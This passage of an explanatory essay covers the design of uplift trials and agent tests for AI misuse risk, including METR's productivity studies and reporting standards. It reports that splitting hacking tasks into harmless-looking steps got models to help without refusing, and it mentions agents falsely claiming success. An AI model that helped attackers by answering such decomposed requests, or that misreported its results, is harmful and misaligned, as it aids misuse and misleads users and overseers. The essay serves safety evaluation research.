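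Researchers can switch to an outcome that still varies, such as time. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. The best agent solved all 39 tasks, and several others solved 38. The researchers then ran a small randomised trial with 20 papers, in which people who worked with an agent finished more than twice as fast as those without one. The true difference is probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent reached the three-hour limit unfinished.

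### When participants won't give up AI

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has also measured how long programming tasks take with and without AI, which got harder when agents became popular. In its first trial, in early 2025, experienced programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, but now considers that trial's results unreliable (METR, 2026).

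Many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% told METR that they had left some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

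A trial can miss most of AI's effect if participants withhold a few tasks. Suppose a programmer has seven ordinary tasks, which each take 2 hours without AI and 1.8 hours with it, and three others, which each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. AI would cut the total from 74 hours to 18.6, a saving of 75%. If the programmer submits only the seven ordinary tasks, the measured saving is 10%.

In METR's second trial, ten programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. Both 95% intervals included zero. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger. A re-analysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of about 20%, compared with 6% overall, by using deliberately high assumptions about the missing programmers and tasks. Nobody can check those assumptions against tasks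 that the programmers never submitted.

Agents also made working time hard to define. Some programmers started on something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken. Trials should report the person's working time and the agent's running time separately, along with the cost of running the agent. If an attacker spends ten minutes setting up an agent that then runs for ten hours, the ten minutes show how much attention the attack needs, and the ten hours show how long defenders have to respond.

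METR is considering changes including shorter and more intensive experiments, higher pay, and tasks that the researchers choose. Misuse trials generally assign tasks already, so participants can't hold back the ones AI would help with most. People may still refuse to join, or join and use AI secretly.

One researcher told Paskov and colleagues to expect much more cheating in uplift studies than in a drug trial, where the control group usually can't get the drug. If AI raises the success rate from 5% to 15%, but a fifth of the control group secretly uses it, the control group's success rate rises to 7%. Measured uplift then falls from 10 points to 8, and the trial needs about 240 people per arm instead of 140. If an agent raises novices' success rate from 1% to 80%, the same amount of cheating would lower measured uplift from 79 points to 63.

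Researchers can make cheating harder by lending participants restricted laptops and blocking AI websites, and they can offer an amnesty after the trial so that people who cheated admit it. Paying people for success makes them try harder, as a real attacker would, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat.

### Results that arrive too late

A trial can take months to plan and run, and the model may change in that time. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues found that a model had begun to refuse many more requests after an update, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. Comparing people who took part before and after such an update would not separate differences between users from the effect of the update. Developers could prevent this problem by guaranteeing researchers access to a fixed version until the study ends.

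Even if researchers fix the model version for a trial, newer models may be available by the time the results appear. Running the old questions on a new model is easy, but repeating a trial means recruiting new people. Researchers could save some of that work by reusing the no-AI results, since an unaided person's chance of success doesn't depend on the model. They would need to repeat a small part of the no-AI arm occasionally to check that the baseline hadn't changed.

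Another interviewee said that studies often confuse how well people can use AI today with how well they could use the same model after a few years of practice. The second matters more for a model that developers can't withdraw. If agents make the user's fluency less important, the gap between the two should shrink, which is another reason to measure how much skill still matters.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from a model's scores on ordinary tests. Researchers would use past trials to estimate how much each test score contributes, apply the formula to new models, and save human trials for spot checks and worrying predictions. This is sensible in principle, but researchers have very little data to fit the formula to. The paper's survey of public evaluations on harmful tasks has nine entries. Four give no sample size, and only one released its data. A formula fitted to chatbot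 trials could also fail badly for agents, because it would include the effect of users who lost or misunderstood the model's advice.

### A trial that includes experts

A better design would randomly assign novices to no AI, a chatbot or an agent, and do the same for experts, which makes six conditions. The chatbot and the agent would use the same model with the same safeguards, so any difference between them would come from how people used it. In a seventh condition, the agent would work alone from a plain statement of the goal. The table uses the novice and the expert from the database example.

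| | No AI | Chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 5% | 80% |
| Experts | 70% | 85% | 88% |
| Skill gap | 69 points | 80 points | 8 points |

The skill gap falls from 80 points with the chatbot to 8 with the agent, a drop of 72 points. Studies should estimate this difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction, because it measures how much less assisted success depends on skill when the same model works as an agent. Comparing each group with the agent-alone condition would also show how much the participants in that group contribute.

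A trial with only novices would find uplifts of 4 and 79 points. That would be important, but it wouldn't show whether the agent let novices catch up with experts or left experts far ahead.

Estimating an interaction can require many participants. The formula is the same as before, except that it sums p(1 − p) over all four groups that use AI and divides by the square of the interaction. Detecting a 72-point drop in the skill gap takes only about seven people per group, although the formula is unreliable for groups that small. Now suppose novices and experts succeed 20% and 50% of the time with the chatbot, and 60% and 75% with the agent. The skill gap falls from 30 points to 15, and detecting that drop takes about 290 people per group, or nearly 1,200 in total. A trial of the median size could therefore detect the 72-point drop but would usually miss the 15-point one.

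Studies should also include tasks hard enough that the agent alone often fails. Suppose novices and experts succeed 60% and 90% of the time with a chatbot, and 96% and 99.3% with an agent. The gap shrinks from 30 points to about 3, but the experts' odds of success are still about six times the novices', and the gap could widen again on a harder task. Researchers should therefore report the odds ratio as well as the gap in points. In the database example, by contrast, the experts' advantage shrinks on both measures, with the odds ratio falling from 108 to 1.8.

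Randomly assigning access to the agent within each skill group shows what the agent does for that group. But researchers can't randomly assign expertise, and experts may also be older, more patient or more used to AI than novices. Recruiting novices and experts with similar experience of AI would remove one of these differences. Some of the researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues train all participants in AI beforehand, or divide them by experience before assigning them at random. Training suits a study of what a determined attacker could learn to do, but it would hide some of the trouble an untrained user has at first.

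Studies would need fewer people if each person did several tasks under different conditions, but what people learn in one condition can affect how they do in the next. Gupta and colleagues used a partial version of this design at Amazon. One group planned an attack without a model on the first day and revised the plan with a model on the second. Two other groups worked only on the first day, one with a model and one without. Comparing the first-day plans shows how much the model helps people start from scratch. The revisions are harder to interpret because no group revised its plan without a model, so some of the improvement could come from the extra day.

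### What agents can show on their own

Testing an agent that works alone doesn't require recruiting participants, and testers can repeat a run as many times as their budget allows. If the agent succeeds in 30 out of 30 runs, testers can be 95% confident that its true success rate is above about 90%, because an agent with a 90% success rate would succeed 30 times in a row only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰).

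That conclusion holds only for the same task and the same prompt. An agent might solve 80% of similar tasks every time and never solve the rest. Thirty runs on one task would then produce either 30 successes or none, and neither result would reveal the overall rate. One run on each of 30 tasks might produce 24 successes, which would put the overall rate between about 63% and 90%.

The value of repeated runs depends on how much the tasks differ. With k tasks and r runs on each, the results are worth about

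kr ÷ [1 + (r − 1)ρ]

independent tests, where ρ is 0 if every task is equally hard for the agent and 1 if the agent always solves or always fails each one. Suppose ρ is 0.5. Running ten tasks three times each is worth 15 independent tests. Running them 30 times each is worth only 19, and no number of runs would take it past 20. Running 30 tasks once each is worth 30. For agent tests, the scarce resource is therefore varied tasks, prompts and targets, and money for more runs can't replace them.

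Testers also have to check how the agent succeeded. Nadgir and colleagues read the logs of capable agents on an earlier, 45-task version of their test. They found 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts and 15 with errors such as wrong answers in the marking key. Weaker agents hadn't got far enough to expose many of these problems.

Several kinds of test can replace part of a human trial.

| Test | What it measures | Main weakness |
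|---|---|---|
| Minimal-instruction runs | Whether the agent needs more than a goal | Testers choose a goal they know is possible |
| Graded expert help | Which knowledge the agent lacks | Hints may not match what real users know |
| Counts of interventions | How often a person steps in | A pasted error and an expert correction both count as one |
| Cost per success | Whether money can replace skill | The user may not recognise success |
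| Novice-style requests | Whether models help with a beginner's plan | The test's designers choose the steps |
| Active defenders | Whether the attack works against people who respond | Results depend on the defenders |

Running an agent with minimal instructions is the most direct test of whether a user has to supply expertise, but testers usually write those instructions. Researchers could ask a hundred novices to describe the same goal in their own words, then run the agent on each description. This would take minutes of each person's time rather than days. If success varied greatly between descriptions, the user's wording would still matter even when nobody intervened after the agent started.

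Testing an agent with different amounts of help shows what an expert would add. The test that Nadgir and colleagues adapted had three levels of difficulty, all with the same questions. At the hardest level, the agent received only the code, the data and a short description file, without instructions for running the code. A hacking test could similarly vary how much the agent is told. If an agent succeeded in 20% of runs with only a goal, 25% when told which program had a flaw and 75% when told what kind of flaw to look for, then knowing the kind of flaw would be the expertise that a novice lacked.

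Testers could measure how much an expert's intervention helps rather than count interventions. To do this, they could restart the agent from just before the intervention and let it continue without help. If the agent succeeded 60% of the time with the expert's correction and 55% without it, the correction added only 5 percentage points.

Cost per success can be used to estimate how much an expert's help is worth to an attacker. In the earlier example, a $50 run that succeeded 30% of the time cost about $167 per success. Suppose an expert who charges $100 an hour spends half an hour on each run and doubles the success rate to 60%. Each run now costs $100, and the cost per success is still about $167. An attacker who could recognise failures and retry as often as needed would have no financial reason to hire the expert. Hiring the expert would be worthwhile if the expert charged less or if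 failures were dangerous.

A failed attempt hurts an attacker more when someone is defending the target. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and after each failure defenders have a 50% chance of noticing and locking the attacker out. An attacker who keeps trying eventually succeeds 46% of the time (0.3 ÷ 0.65). If a skilled user could make the agent quieter, cutting the lockout risk to 10% without changing the chance of success per attempt, the figure would be 81%. Tests without defenders can't detect this advantage, so they may understate how much skill matters.

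### Testing the requests a novice would make

In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues designed eight hacking tasks that an unskilled attacker might attempt and divided each into harmless-looking steps. Experts checked that each step was feasible. The researchers then tested ten models, which rarely refused the individual steps, even when they recognised a safety concern in a separate test. Most of the models produced complete, working code.

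A benchmark like this measures how models respond to a beginner's requests, and testers can rerun it cheaply on each new model. But dividing an attack into sensible steps takes knowledge, which the designers and experts supplied here. An actual beginner might ask for the wrong steps or leave one out. An agent that divides up the work itself would remove that obstacle, though it might also be more likely to recognise the purpose and refuse.

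Che and colleagues also ran a study in which 38 novices made 101 attempts at the tasks. Those who had AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 1.71. A second analysis compared the effects task by task and also found a benefit from AI-written code, but it was not statistically significant.

Weaker participants gained more. Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. This is some evidence that AI makes skill matter less, even among novices. But part of the difference could be regression to the mean. If the researchers ranked people by their scores without AI, some of the lowest scorers had probably done worse than usual by chance and would have improved anyway. A separate skill test beforehand would avoid this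 problem.

### Which questions still need people?

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that most safety tests use people only to judge a model's answers, so they can't show what a person could do with those answers. RAND's hacking trial supports using human participants, because testing the models alone would not have shown where novices benefited or how often the models refused people's requests.

Measuring the baseline requires human participants, because testing an agent can't show what a novice or an expert could do without its help. When success is rare, the baseline is also the part of an uplift estimate that needs the largest samples.

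The hacking and robotics tests also don't show whether novices can set up an agent, because researchers ran the agents. A short trial could test this by giving untrained people a computer, some money and a goal, then observing whether they choose a suitable agent, get it running and understand its final report.

Such a trial might need very few people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* rejects formal hypothesis tests for uplift studies and recommends rich descriptions of how AI changes people's behaviour. This approach works well for finding obstacles. If a setup problem stops one novice in five, there is an 89% chance that it will stop at least one person in a study of ten (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But a study of ten people can't show whether the problem affects 5% of novices or 40%, and a decision about safeguards may depend on that.

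Laboratory work also still needs people, at least until robots can do all of it. An agent can't check by touch whether a tube is properly closed, and a simulated novice can't reproduce the mistakes people make with their hands. Laboratory trials should give some participants an agent that runs the software and orders supplies, since the largest trial so far tested only chatbots.

Experts need separate trials because they may gain the most from a model that still makes mistakes. But they are expensive to recruit, and one researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied law students because practising lawyers cost too much. For misuse, the most relevant participants would be real attackers, whom nobody can recruit. Security professionals can have similar skills, but they have different motives and don't risk arrest.

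Participants in all these trials know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how hard they try, a problem that running an agent alone avoids. Someone who expects an agent to succeed might leave it running for hours, while a sceptic might stop it after the first error. That behaviour is part of the result in a study of realistic use, but a study of what the agent can do should restart failed runs automatically.

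### Saying who the user is supposed to be

The people tested as "novices" may differ greatly from one study to another. For its biological attack scenarios, Amazon required participants to have taken at least one college-level course in a subject such as microbiology but excluded anyone with a degree in the life sciences. For the nuclear scenarios, it set no minimum. Participants also received a persona with a life history and a motive for the attack. A persona can give participants a goal but can't change what they know, so the limits on education still matter.

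Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes that developers describe the assumed attacker before testing a model. The description would cover six attributes:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field
- organisational capacity
- operational infrastructure
- financial capacity
- the time available

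For a hacking test, the profile might be a person who can program but knows nothing about security, works alone from a laptop, and has $1,000 and a month to spend. These details can determine the result. If an agent run costs $50 and succeeds 10% of the time, $1,000 buys 20 runs and an 88% chance of at least one success. Someone with $100 could afford only two runs and would have a 19% chance. If a developer reported only the 10% success rate, readers wouldn't know which of these people the test was about.

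For agents, the profile should also include the user's experience with AI and whether the user could tell when the agent falsely claims success. Writing the profile beforehand prevents a developer from choosing an imagined user after seeing the results to make the model look safe.

Studies need to report at least three scores, for people alone, the AI alone and people with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to publish these along with the uplift ratio and confidence intervals. Reporting the same three scores for experts would show whether the user's skill still mattered.

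Existing reporting standards cover parts of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists what developers should disclose when they test models on chemical and biological questions, including the threat the test is meant to represent, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs and the uncertainty in the results. If developers compare the model with people, they should report who the participants were and how researchers recruited them. They should also state which results would have changed their conclusion. According to Gupta and colleagues, no model report had met all of STREAM's criteria.

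STREAM is mainly for tests without participants, though it has some preliminary advice on uplift studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives 33 guidelines for trials with people. Tests of agents fall between the two, because a person may only write the goal and approve a few steps. Reports on agent tests should therefore include the exact instructions, every intervention and who made it, the budget for each run, the number of failed runs, and how the testers confirmed success.

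Publishing the exact instructions for a successful attack could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body in the report.
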